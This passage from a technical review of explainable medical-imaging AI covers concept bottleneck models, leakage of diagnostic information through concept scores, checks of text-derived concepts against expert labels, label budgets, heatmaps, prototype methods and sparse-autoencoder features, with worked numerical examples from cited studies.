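If streaks occur in 60% of melanomas and the average prediction is 0.6, the term is zero. If the average is 0.3, the term is 0.6 × log 2, or about 0.42.

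A network can satisfy the penalty with wrong predictions, as long as their average is right. For example, it can give every melanoma a score of 0.6 for streaks without finding streaks in any image. The penalty raised the average score for an atypical pigment network in melanomas from 0.00 to the stated frequency of 0.97, but the F1 for that concept was still only 0.61.

The method nevertheless recognised concepts much better than the four zero-shot models in the comparison. Its F1 was 0.690 on PH2 and 0.790 on WBCatt, compared with 0.438 and 0.414 for the best zero-shot results. Training on real concept labels gave 0.754 and 0.888. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues say where their frequencies came from only for two other collections, for which a language model supplied them. If they counted the PH2 and WBCatt frequencies from existing concept labels, a developer without labels should expect worse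 results.

The errors hurt diagnosis far more on PH2 than on blood cells. On blood cells, a CBM built this way scored 0.952, almost as high as one trained on full labels (0.961). On PH2 it scored 0.452, compared with 0.771 for the fully labelled CBM and 0.950 for an ordinary network. A variant that queries one concept at a time, and so can avoid unreliable ones, scored 0.875.

### Adding guideline text

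MedCBR, the main model in the study by Harmanani and colleagues, still requires full concept labels. For its ultrasound collection of 1,875 images, a radiologist labelled 15 descriptors for each lesion, such as its shape and margin. This would take up to 38 hours at the reading speed assumed for the knees.

This method adds text from BI-RADS, the standard system for reporting breast images. A vision-language model writes a short report from an image, its concept labels, the diagnosis and the BI-RADS text. A CLIP-type network then learns to match images to these reports while also predicting the concepts and the diagnosis. In use, a language model writes an explanation from the network's predictions and the BI-RADS text.

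MedCBR was the most accurate model in the comparison, with AUCs of 0.942 on ultrasound and 0.840 on mammograms. But it calculates the diagnosis directly from the image features and predicts the concepts in a separate branch, so correcting a concept would not change the diagnosis. The written explanation is a medically sensible account of how the concepts could support the diagnosis, which may differ from how the network reached it. When the team made the diagnosis depend on the concepts, the AUCs fell to 0.920 and 0.831. A developer who wants a true bottleneck would probably accept that loss.

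The measures in the following table differ too much for a ranking.

| Model | Work for the expert | Images | Concept accuracy | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early ClinicXAI, six concepts | Reading 100 reports and grouping phrases | 2,374 chest X-rays | Top concept captures 97.1% | F1 0.942 |
| XpertXAI | Listing concepts (20 minutes) | 35,893 chest X-rays | F1 0.842 | F1 0.866 |
| XpertCausal | Refining the list and filling in one table | 40,083 chest X-rays | AUC 0.801 | AUC 0.797 |
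| ACT, approved statements | Specifying relevant evidence | 2,612 CT scans for testing diagnoses | AUC 0.675 to 0.749 on other scans | AUC 0.751 over 86 conditions |
| Label-free CBM | Reading the concept list (advisable) | Breast ultrasound; mammograms | Not tested in this comparison | AUC 0.600; 0.700 |
| Prior-guided CBM | Estimating frequencies | 200 skin images; 10,198 blood cells | F1 0.690; 0.790 | F1 0.452; 0.952 |
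| MedCBR | Labelling every lesion | Breast ultrasound; mammograms | Best of four models tested | AUC 0.942; 0.840 |

### How concept scores leak information

Suppose 100 chest X-rays all show an opacity, a pale patch in the lung. Fifty of the patients have pneumonia and fifty have cancer. The correct label is "opacity present" for every film, so the label can't help separate the two diseases. But a jointly trained CBM could learn to score the pneumonia films 0.9 and the cancer films 0.7. Both scores round to "present", so the concept predictions are 100% accurate, and the second part of the model can still separate the diseases by checking whether the score is above 0.8.

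This is called leakage, because the concept score carries information about the diagnosis that the concept itself does not. The clinician reads that the model diagnosed pneumonia because it found an opacity, but the real reason is whatever made the network output 0.9 instead of 0.7. Correcting the score could then be dangerous. A clinician who is certain that a film from a patient with cancer shows an opacity might raise the score from 0.7 to 1, and the model would switch its diagnosis to pneumonia.

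*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic case, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. Training therefore rewards the network for encoding any evidence of spread in the tumour grade score.

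The team also trained models on an artificial task with two yes-or-no concepts, in which the answer was "yes" if either concept was present. With λ = 0.01, the scores for the first concept were closer to the answers than to the concept's actual values.

### Measuring leakage

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a concept *c* and a diagnosis *y* it is

*I*(*c*; *y*) = Σ *p*(*c*, *y*) × log₂ [*p*(*c*, *y*) / (*p*(*c*) × *p*(*y*))],

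where *p* is the share of images with a given value or pair of values. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a concept leaks information about the task when the predicted score has higher mutual information with the diagnosis than the true label has. In the opacity example, the true label is always "present" and has 0 bits of information about the diagnosis. The score identifies the diagnosis perfectly and has 1 bit, so the leakage is 1 bit.

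Parisini and colleagues turn this comparison into a score for the whole model, and use a second score to measure how much extra information the concepts carry about one another. They report that the scores predict well how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts. Calculating them requires true concept labels, so a developer who avoided expert labels during training still has to buy some to measure leakage.

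A low leakage score does not show that a model bases its diagnosis on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for a standard CBM and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with many numbers and so has more room for hidden information. The concept scores of another model, ECBM, contained little hidden information, with task leakage of only 0.002, but this was because ECBM predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

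### Reducing leakage

The surest remedy is to train the two parts independently and round every concept to "present" or "absent" before calculating the diagnosis. Parisini and colleagues note that such a model can't leak by their definition. In the opacity example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1 and the hidden signal disappears. The model then can't distinguish pneumonia from cancer, and it shouldn't, because the concept list doesn't contain enough information to do so. XpertXAI's design probably gives it much of this protection. Its decision tree learns from yes-or-no labels, and a tree trained on zeros and ones normally splits at 0.5, which has the same effect as rounding.

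Adding the missing concept addresses the cause, but someone has to label that concept. Increasing λ penalizes the network more for distorting a concept. The second part of the model, *f*, also has to be flexible enough to represent how findings interact. If the diagnosis depends on a combination of findings and *f* can only add them up, training rewards the network for encoding the combination in the concept scores.

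A developer could instead let the diagnosis use some image features directly, so the concepts don't have to encode the extra information. Koh and colleagues warn that a clinician could then no longer cleanly correct a single concept, because those features might also contain information about it.

Rounding doesn't guarantee that the network recognises a concept for the right reason. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* cites earlier work showing that an accurate concept predictor may rely on features unrelated to the concept. A network could report "absent lung markings", a sign of pneumothorax, because it detects a chest drain. The original shortcut would then remain, labelled as a clinical sign, and the developer would have to compare films with and without drains to find it.

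### Accurate diagnoses with the wrong concepts

With 28 concepts, the early ClinicXAI rarely put the right concept first, yet its diagnostic F1 was 0.757, close to the ordinary network's 0.780. It could confuse one concept with another and still reach the right diagnosis because 24 of the 28 indicated cancer. On one film it correctly identified a mass but ranked "hilar mass", a mass at the root of the lung, second, although the report did not mention one. That error doesn't change the diagnosis of cancer, but it would mislead a doctor who wants to know where the tumour is.

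Wu and colleagues found stranger cases when they examined ACT's classifiers for 221 conditions. Only 97 of the 376,194 statements ranked first for any condition. A statement about calcium deposits in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Calcified arteries are more common in older people, and they suggest that the classifiers may be using signs of age and cardiovascular disease. A classifier that relies on these signs can rank patients fairly well without detecting the condition itself. The rankings describe each classifier in general, so they don't show which statements decided an individual patient's result.

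The team then restricted 86 of the classifiers to approved statements. Their average AUC was 0.751, compared with 0.741 when they could use every statement. In many cases the leading statements had changed from doubtful proxies to plausible clinical evidence, but the AUC alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer the new explanations. The restricted classifiers may still use some of the old information, because the match between a scan and an approved statement can reflect signs of age such as calcium, even after "calcification" is removed from the list.

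## Checking text-derived concepts against expert labels

TextCAVs, ACT and label-free bottlenecks all depend on a vision-language model to connect a phrase with what an image shows. If the prompt "spiculated margin" matches smooth nodules as well as spiky ones, any explanation that mentions spiculation is unreliable, and the model's diagnostic AUC won't reveal the problem. To check a prompt, the developer asks experts to label a sample of images for the concept and compares their labels with the prompt's scores.

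### How many images a check needs

Sensitivity is the share of images with the concept that the prompt flags. Specificity is the share of images without the concept that it correctly leaves unflagged. Only images that show the concept help to estimate sensitivity, and the number needed is about

positives = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the sensitivity the developer expects and *d* is the acceptable error, with 95% confidence. For a sensitivity near 80% and an error of 10 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62 positive images. If 5% of images show the concept, a random sample has to contain about 1,240 images, which would take one reader just over ten hours at 30 seconds each. Halving the error to 5 points quadruples the work, to 246 positives and about 41 hours.

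The sample also contains 1,178 negatives, enough to estimate specificity to within about two points. Specificity is especially important for uncommon concepts. A prompt with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag about 50 of the 62 positives, but also 118 of the negatives, so 70% of the flagged images would not show the concept. A developer who used them as the positive half of a probe set would mostly be testing something other than the concept.

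Detecting a very poor prompt takes fewer expert labels. A prompt with a true AUC of 0.85 would almost never score near 0.50 on a sample of 20 positives and 20 negatives, so a score that low is enough to reject the prompt.

Searching radiology reports for likely positives, as for a probe set, would reduce the number of films that must be read to find 62 positives to about 78, at the 80% accuracy assumed earlier. But this search finds obvious cases like those the vision-language model learned from, so the prompt's measured sensitivity will probably be too high.

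Using the prompt itself to select the images causes a different problem, because the sensitivity estimate can then depend on very few positives among the unflagged images. Suppose the prompt flags 1,350 of 10,000 films. An expert reads 200 of the flagged films and finds the concept in 60, then reads 200 of the others and finds it in two. Scaled up to the whole collection, that is about 405 positives among the flagged films and 87 among the rest, for an estimated sensitivity of 82%. The work takes about three hours, but with only two positives to go on, the true rate among unflagged films could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%, which would put the sensitivity between 57% and 97%.

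Developers often try several wordings of a prompt. They should choose the wording on one set of labelled images and test it on another, because the best of ten wordings will look better than it is on the images used to choose it. Having a second expert label the sample also helps, because no prompt can closely match labels that experts disagree on. In one of the lung studies described earlier, agreement on lobulation was as low as a kappa of 0.27.

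### When a prompt detects the diagnosis instead

A prompt can get a good AUC for a concept without recognising it. Suppose experts have labelled 200 lung nodules for spiculation:

| | Spiculated | Not spiculated |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 60 | 40 |
| Benign | 10 | 90 |

The prompt "spiculated nodule" gives every malignant nodule a score of 0.9 and every benign one 0.1, whatever its margin looks like. Pairing each of the 70 spiculated nodules with each of the 130 others makes 9,100 pairs. The spiculated nodule scores higher in 5,400 of these pairs and ties in 3,300. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (5,400 + 1,650) / 9,100, or 0.77.

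Calculating the AUC separately for malignant and benign nodules reveals the fault, because the AUC is 0.50 in both groups. This check needs no extra labels if the diagnoses are already on file, but it splits the positives between two groups. The benign group here has only ten positives, so a developer may need to look for more.

### Breast lesions and lung nodules

Ma and Gilhuijs compared text prompts with trained concept models on breast masses and calcifications (small deposits of calcium) in digitised mammograms, and on lung nodules in the LIDC-IDRI scans. The concepts described the shape and margin of masses, the form and distribution of calcifications, breast density, and seven properties of nodules. The test sets contained 377 masses, 324 calcifications and 213 nodules.

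For the zero-shot test, Ma and Gilhuijs wrote positive and negative prompts for each concept. Mammo-CLIP, trained on mammograms and their reports, scored the breast images, and CT-CLIP, trained on chest CT scans and their reports, scored the nodules. Both had average concept AUCs of around 0.50, no better than chance. Ma and Gilhuijs don't say whether the models received the cropped lesion or the whole scan. This could matter because a prompt about "the nodule" is ambiguous on a scan that shows several.

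They then trained CBMs with concept labels for different shares of the patients. One version also used priors, meaning the expected frequency of each concept in benign and malignant lesions. For patients without concept labels, these guided training much as in the Prior-guided Concept Predictor. The priors also set the starting weights of the part of the model that calculates the diagnosis. For each concept, the starting weight was

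*w* = logit P(malignant | present) − logit P(malignant | absent),

where logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If 80% of spiculated nodules and 30% of other nodules were malignant, the weight for spiculation would start at 1.39 + 0.85 = 2.24, so the model would treat spiculation as evidence of cancer from the outset.

| Average concept AUC | Masses | Calcifications | Nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompts | about 0.50 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
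| 10% of patients labelled, no priors | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.597 |
| 10% of patients labelled, priors from the data | 0.741 | 0.787 | 0.642 |
| Average for 0–20% labelled, no priors | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.547 |
| Average for 0–20% labelled, manual priors | 0.681 | 0.726 | 0.626 |
| Average for 0–20% labelled, priors from the data | 0.716 | 0.757 | 0.629 |

The "10%" counts only the labels used to train the model image by image, so it understates how many labels the better model used. Ma and Gilhuijs calculated the priors in the third row from concept statistics for the training patients, which required labels for those patients. They also used concept labels from validation patients to decide how strongly to enforce the expected frequencies. They acknowledge that any saving depends on having a suitable prior, which might come from old annotations.

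The manual priors are a fairer guide for a developer who has no such archive. Ma and Gilhuijs based them on general radiology knowledge, including the BI-RADS reporting standard. These priors kept about three-quarters of the improvement for masses and calcifications and nearly all of it for nodules. The results still depended on some extra labels, because they reused the setting tuned on validation labels. They are available only as averages over 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% labelling.

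It is also unclear how much the priors helped the model detect the concepts. Removing the starting weights lowered the average AUC for masses the most, from 0.716 to 0.653, while removing the expected frequencies hardly changed it. Ma and Gilhuijs think good starting weights stabilise training. But weights that link spiculation to cancer could also lead the network to give malignant lesions higher spiculation scores, which would raise the concept AUC in the same way as the prompt in the example above. Ma and Gilhuijs report only the average over all concepts, so their results can't rule this out. Separate AUCs for benign and malignant lesions would help settle it.

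With 10% of patients labelled, the prior-guided models diagnosed the lesions with AUCs of 0.825 for masses, 0.767 for calcifications and 0.764 for nodules. Replacing wrong concept predictions with the recorded labels raised these to 0.836, 0.801 and 0.903. The large improvement for nodules may be partly because the radiologists who rated the nodules' features in LIDC-IDRI also supplied the malignancy ratings that served as the diagnosis.

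### Skin photographs and chest X-rays

Text-derived concepts have done much better in dermatology. The University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) describes MONET, which researchers there and at Stanford built to connect images of skin disease with medical terms. They trained this CLIP model on 105,550 skin images and descriptions from medical papers and textbooks.

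The team checked MONET against the SkinCon labels on 1,645 photographs. In early results, its AUC averaged 0.766 over 21 concepts and exceeded 0.7 for 19 of them. Ordinary CLIP averaged 0.692, as did a ResNet-50 trained on SkinCon's own concept labels. *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)*, the model's later download page on Hugging Face, more cautiously describes MONET as competitive with supervised models. SkinCon is a small training set for a ResNet-50, so a supervised model with more labels might well do better.

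The comparison left out the 27 SkinCon concepts with fewer than 30 positive images. Text could save the most expert time on rare concepts, but these had too few expert labels to check the text-derived versions. Even with 30 positive images, a sensitivity near 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

Two dermatologists also looked at the images that scored highest for redness and confirmed that they were red. Such a check takes only minutes and can expose a badly wrong prompt, but it can't show how many red images the prompt missed.

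An average AUC of 0.77 is too low for telling a clinician that a particular lesion is ulcerated, but it can still be useful for comparing large groups of images, because many of the errors cancel out. The MONET team used the model to compare skin images from hospitals in Vienna and Barcelona, and found that redness was associated with benign lesions in Vienna but with malignant ones in Barcelona. A classifier trained on the Vienna images had an AUC of 0.885 in Vienna but only 0.707 in Barcelona. In one group of reddish Barcelona images, it classified 55 of 74 malignant lesions as benign.

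Text also works well for broad findings on chest X-rays. CheXzero used only text prompts to reach the AUC of 0.932 for pleural effusion described earlier. Its weaker result for pneumothorax at a Spanish hospital is a reason to repeat the check locally.

### Why text works for some concepts and not others

Size is one likely reason. A large effusion can cover a third of a chest film, while the spikes around a nodule may be a millimetre wide. If a developer shrinks a film 35 cm across to 256 pixels, as in the TextCAVs experiment, each pixel covers about 1.4 mm and the spikes largely disappear. Ma and Gilhuijs note that models trained on scans and reports mostly learn broad information, often about whole organs. This is plausible because training matches a whole report to a whole image, and the words "large right effusion" help to pick out the matching film much more than a remark about the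 margin of one nodule does.

The same problem can arise in dermatology. *A Hierarchical Benchmark of Foundation Models for Dermatology* (2026) describes a "granularity gap", in which a model may be good at broad screening but struggle to separate closely related conditions.

Labels taken from reports can also be wrong because doctors leave findings out. *Measuring What Matters* lists CheXpert among the concept datasets with missing labels, because many of its findings are marked "not mentioned". Some training methods count unmentioned findings as absent, as did the program that labelled films for XpertXAI. In *AlphaRAD* (2026), a language model extracts the findings from each chest X-ray report. Training then draws an image's negative examples from all the findings in the collection that its own report doesn't confirm, including those the report describes as uncertain. If a film shows a small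 effusion that the radiologist left out, the model being trained may therefore learn that the film has no effusion.

Negation is another possible cause. "Effusion" and "no effusion" share a key word but have opposite meanings, and reports often state that a finding is absent. If a model places the two phrases close together, the difference that the zero-shot formula relies on is small. A developer can measure the phrases' similarity without any images. A very high similarity is a warning sign, although the model may still rank images correctly.

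Finally, the training data may contain little about the concept. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Derm1M* that only about 0.13% of the 15 million image-text pairs in one widely used biomedical collection concern skin. They assembled more than a million skin pairs, many with text that describes visual features such as colour and border. MONET's training texts probably also described such features, since textbook captions often explain what to notice in the picture. Radiologists write reports to answer clinical questions, so they have less reason to describe every margin.

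No study here separates these causes, and a model's reputation is a poor substitute for testing it on the concept. MONET identifies many skin concepts, but Yan and colleagues found that it correctly diagnosed only 30% of images in a collection with seven kinds of lesion, compared with 63% for the more general BiomedCLIP. *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision-Language Learning* (2026) introduces a newer model that did best on 10 of 11 zero-shot tests. It scored 0.824 on polyps, 0.460 on a collection of retinal photographs, and 0.722 on pneumonia, where another model scored 0.911. These tests mostly concern diagnoses, so they don't show how well the models recognise finer concepts.

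### General-purpose multimodal models

Mammo-CLIP and CT-CLIP compare an image with a phrase. Newer multimodal models can answer questions about an image in words, so a developer could ask one whether a nodule is spiculated. The failures of the older models are not evidence that the newer ones will fail.

There is little direct evidence on how well general-purpose models label medical concepts. In *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026) tested four such models of moderate size. They drew a box around part of an image and asked the model to name what was inside, without giving it any examples. The models chose exactly the right name for 62% to 88% of objects. Recognising an object is a different task from judging a tumour's margin, but the boxes are worth copying because they make clear which lesion the question is about.

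*Medical-Checklist* (2026) tests medical models more directly, by having them choose the correct caption for an image from two that differ in a single medical word or phrase. Four specialised medical models did badly enough to raise doubts about whether they understood the images, despite excellent results on some other tasks, such as answering questions about medical images. A developer could easily adapt the test by pairing "a nodule with a spiculated margin" with "a nodule with a smooth margin" and comparing how often the model chooses the expert's answer with the 50% expected from guessing.

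Larger or newer general-purpose models may do much better than any of these. A developer can test them on the same 62 positives and a sample of negatives if the hospital allows the images to be sent off-site or the model can run locally.

### Spending a small label budget

A model's image features can still be useful when a prompt fails. They may separate spiculated nodules from smooth ones even if the model maps the phrase "spiculated nodule" to the wrong place. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) use these features in a method called VH-CBM, which discards the text scores and uses a small number of expert labels to learn where each concept lies among the image features.

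The method fits a Gaussian process for each concept. This is a statistical model that predicts a new image's label from labelled images nearby and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The influence of a labelled image at distance *r* in the feature space is proportional to

exp(−*r*² / 2ρ²),

where training adjusts ρ to control how far a label's influence reaches. With the starting value of 1.41, a labelled image at distance 1 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 3 has a weight of 0.10. An image far from every labelled example therefore gets an uncertain prediction.

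Debole and colleagues tested the method on artificial shapes, faces, birds and about 10,000 images of skin lesions. On the skin images, three models that relied on vision-language models for their concepts had concept AUCs between 0.50 and 0.57. After experts had labelled the equivalent of 340 images, about 5% of the training set, VH-CBM reached 0.88 with CLIP's image features and 0.92 with features from DINO, a network trained only on images. An ordinary CBM with the same number of labels reached 0.80. However, the seven concepts in the skin collection were types of lesion, so the result may not apply to properties such as an irregular border.

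The method can also choose which labels to buy. It starts with 40 fully labelled images. In each round, it draws 95 more at random, finds the combinations of image and concept about which it is most uncertain, and asks the expert to label only those. The number of labels per round is the same as for labelling every concept on 60 images. After five rounds, the choice had made little difference to the accuracy of the concepts, which the table gives as average F1:

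| Images | CLIP, uncertain labels | CLIP, random images | DINO, uncertain labels | DINO, random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Faces | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Skin lesions | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Choosing the uncertain labels helped slightly with CLIP but not with DINO. It may also take the expert longer, because there are more images to open. For a list of seven concepts, labelling 60 images in full takes 48 minutes at the reading speeds assumed earlier, while the same 420 labels spread over 95 images would take about 64 minutes. A hospital with a short concept list could therefore label random images and lose little or nothing.

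A simpler classifier may also be enough, since with DINO features, a linear classifier did about as well as VH-CBM on faces and skin lesions. The Gaussian process is more useful when the developer needs trustworthy probabilities, for example to decide which predictions to show to a clinician.

This suggests labeling a small sample first to test the prompt. If the prompt works, the developer needs no concept labels for training. If it fails, the developer can use the same labels to start training a classifier on the image features, then buy labels for more randomly chosen images until accuracy stops improving. The classifier needs separate test images, because the original sample has become training data. If the budget can't cover every concept, it makes sense to start with those that most affect the diagnosis. *Measuring What Matters* uses a similar rule to decide which predictions a person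 should correct once a model is in use.

### Working with a concept predictor that makes mistakes

Even a well-tested concept predictor will be wrong about some images, and these errors can be easy to miss when the diagnosis is correct. For one PH2 image of a melanoma, a method that checks concepts one at a time reached the right diagnosis after five concepts, even though its predictor had got two of them wrong. In *ReCAP*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026) try to make such explanations more reliable without retraining the predictor.

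ReCAP allows the predictor to abstain. It runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. If they vary too much, the concept counts as unanswered. The program then picks the next concept to consult by how well the possible answers would separate the diagnoses. It measures the remaining doubt as *G* = 1 − Σ*p*², where *p* is the probability of each diagnosis. Two equally likely diagnoses give 0.5, and probabilities of 90% and 10% give 0.18. For each concept, it adds up

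(probability of the answer)³ × (*G* after that answer)

over the answers "yes", "no" and "unanswered", and picks the concept with the lowest total.

Suppose melanoma and a benign mole are equally likely. A "yes" for blue-white veil would raise the probability of melanoma to 90%, and a "no" would lower it to 10%. If both answers are equally likely, the total is 2 × 0.5³ × 0.18 = 0.045. A "yes" or "no" for irregular streaks would be just as informative, but the predictor abstains on them 60% of the time, so their total is 2 × 0.2³ × 0.18 + 0.6³ × 0.5 = 0.11. ReCAP consults the veil first because its total is lower. Once the diagnosis is clear enough, ReCAP removes any concept whose absence would barely change the probabilities and would leave the diagnosis the same.

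Nahiduzzaman and colleagues tested ReCAP on retinal photographs, breast ultrasound, skin images, knee X-rays and blood cells. With the strongest earlier method, 27.1% of correct diagnoses rested on at least one wrong concept. ReCAP reduced this to 9.6%. It also had higher average diagnostic accuracy (85.8% compared with 83.8%) and used fewer concepts per explanation (2.0 on average compared with 4.7).

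Shorter explanations contain fewer errors partly because they make fewer claims. In a simulation where every concept was equally error-prone, all the methods were about equally reliable when they used the same number of concepts. But on the blood cells, more than 90% of ReCAP's explanations were free of errors at every length from 2 to 10 concepts, while most of the other methods became less reliable as they added concepts. This suggests that ReCAP also avoids the less reliable concepts. ReCAP may drop a finding because it doesn't change the diagnosis, but a clinician might still want to see it.

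Abstention only catches mistakes the predictor is uncertain about. If a prompt leads the predictor to label every malignant nodule as spiculated, it could give the same confident answer each time, and ReCAP would not reject it. To discover the error, the developer would need nodules with expert labels for spiculation, including malignant ones with smooth margins.

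## Explanations that need no concept labels

Developers at a hospital with no concept labels, no budget to buy them, and no text prompt validated against expert labels can still explain a model's output. They can show clinicians which parts of an image mattered, or set the image beside similar ones from the training data. They can also use an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the model's features and name the patterns afterwards. These options need no concept labels at the start, but someone still has to work out which clinical finding each explanation reflects.

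### What a heatmap adds together

Grad-CAM, as described earlier, is a weighted sum of the maps in a network's last convolutional layer. The weight of map *k* is the average, over its *N* positions, of how fast the diagnosis output *y* rises as the map's value *A* increases there:

*w*ₖ = (1/*N*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ

heatmap value at a position = max(0, Σ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ)

In the earlier example of a chest film with a collapsed lung and a drain, suppose the last layer has only two maps, one for lung edges and one for tubes. At one position in the upper chest, the edge map is 2 and the tube map is 3. If the weights are 0.1 for the edge and 0.5 for the tube, the heatmap value is 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7, most of it from the tube. A sound classifier with weights of 0.85 for the edge and 0 for the tube would also produce 1.7. Grad-CAM adds the weighted maps together, so the viewer can't tell these two classifiers apart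 at that position.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, distinguish among heatmap methods that use gradients, such as Grad-CAM, propagation methods, which pass the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, and perturbation methods, which alter parts of the input and record how the output changes.

Some heatmaps are also unreliable guides to which parts of an image influenced the model's output. Nicolson and colleagues' study of foetal ultrasound cites earlier work in which many heatmap methods produced explanations that did not depend on the underlying model. Published studies rarely report checking for such problems. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 387 studies of explainable ultrasound models. In 280 of them (72.4%), it found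 an explanation but identified no evaluation of it. Only 17 reported an assessment by experts, a numerical test of the explanation or a measure of its clinical usefulness. Shi and colleagues worked mainly from abstracts and database records, so they may have missed evaluations described only in the full papers.

### Comparing parts of images

ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype method, learns a set of prototypes, each of which is part of a training image. For a new image, it measures how closely some part of the image resembles each prototype and calculates the score for a class as

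score = Σ (similarity to prototype × weight of prototype for that class).

If a patch of a foetal skull has a similarity of 0.8 to a prototype from a 31-week foetus, and that prototype has a weight of 2 for the class "30 to 32 weeks", the match adds 1.6 to the class's score. Training requires only the correct answer for each image. As in a CBM, the explanation is part of the model's calculation.

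However, a clinician can't inspect dozens of comparisons for every scan. The gestational-age model of Nicolson and colleagues had 65 prototypes. After the team removed prototype weights below 0.25 and retrained the model, four prototypes accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average, up from 42%, so showing only those four still leaves out a fifth of the reasoning.

Two patches match when their internal features are similar, and those features may reflect brightness or texture that a clinician would not notice. A developer who wants to know what matched patches share has to test for it, for example by changing one property of a patch and measuring the similarity again.

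Counterfactual images avoid some of this guesswork by changing the patient's own image until the prediction flips. If the model stops predicting pneumothorax when only the drain is removed from the chest film, the viewer has a strong clue that the model was relying on the drain. But a second model has to generate the altered image, and Nicolson and colleagues note that such models offer limited guarantees that the image will be plausible or clinically meaningful.

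### Finding concepts inside the model

As the two-map example shows, a heatmap could be more informative if it kept each map's contribution separate. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP), which does this by passing the output score backwards through selected channels only. CRP produces a separate heatmap for each channel and a number for how much that channel contributed to the prediction. For the chest film, it could show a large contribution from one channel along the drain and a small one from another along the lung edge.

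The channels have no names, so a person has to look at images in which a channel mattered and decide what it stands for, for example "tube". A channel may also respond to several things, such as tubes, ribs and the edges of clothing, in which case no single name fits it.

Sparse autoencoders try to separate such mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of features *f* as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *MEDCONCEPT*, use for CT scans, the steps are

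*z* = max(0, *W*ₑ*f* + *b*ₑ) and *f*′ = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d.

Each entry of *z* says how strongly one direction is present, and *f*′ is the attempt to rebuild the original features from those strengths. Training minimises

‖*f* − *f*′‖² + λ Σ|*z*|.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of *z* to zero. One film might then be represented as 1.5 times direction 12 plus 0.4 times direction 307. If direction 12 is active only on films with chest drains, a developer can name it "chest drain". Training needs no labels of any kind, but the formula does not require a direction to match a clinical finding.

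A few directions can retain much of the useful information. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on the features of 909,873 CT and MRI slices. With only ten directions, one model's AUC for recognising anatomy fell from 0.907 to about 0.80. That is 87.8% of the original AUC, though guessing would keep 55%.

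The developer still has to check whether the diagnosis depends on an active direction, for example with TCAV's directional derivative. For prostate cancer grading, *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) describes a more direct test: removing a named feature and checking whether the predicted grade changes.

### Naming and checking what the algorithm found

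Haque and colleagues name their directions automatically. They compiled a vocabulary of abdominal terms from a public medical database, expanded it with ChatGPT, and gave each direction the closest term in the shared space of Merlin, a vision-language model for CT. A direction therefore gets a name even if nothing in the vocabulary matches it. Any mismatch between Merlin's image and text features carries over to the names, as with TextCAVs.

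The team then used MedGemma, a medical language model, to check whether each patient's radiology report supported the 25 most active concepts. On one collection of CT scans, the report supported a median of 30% to 35% of them. On another, it supported less than 10%, and MedGemma classified over 80% as contradicted or unsupported. Some of the rejected concepts may have been visible in the scan but missing from the report, but the study had no clinicians check the scans for them.

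Naming features from reports has worked better for some models than for others. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that writes chest X-ray reports. GPT-4o wrote a description of each discovered feature from 50 examples, and the team tested whether the description predicted when the feature would be active on new examples. Only 288 of 16,384 features (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The successes included a feature for placing or removing chest tubes, with an F1 of 0.96. GPT-4o was given only text, so some of the failures may be visual features it could not have described.

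Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, had more success with abdominal CT, partly because they tried to name only features that predicted future disease. A language model compared the reports of patients in whom a feature was strongly active with those of other patients and proposed a name for the feature. It then used that name to sort new reports into the two groups. A name passed if the model sorted at least 75% of the reports correctly. Names passed for 52.5% of the features from CT images.

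One feature that failed, I76, was associated with later infection and sepsis. Radiologists looked at the images in which it was most active and saw severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel. The feature had a clear clinical meaning, but the reports did not mention this finding consistently enough for the language model to identify it.

Automatic checks can also be easier to pass than they look. Wesp and colleagues had MedGemma describe 100 features from each of two image models, then pick the right description from five for the same images. It succeeded for 83 features from one model and 70 from the other, compared with 20 expected by chance. But these were the features that scored best for consistency, and the wrong descriptions came from other features at random, so telling an abdominal CT from a knee MRI is enough to pass many of the tests. The descriptions mostly covered scan type,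 viewing plane, anatomy and patient demographics, and the image collection excluded diseased patients, so the study provides little evidence about findings such as effusion. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

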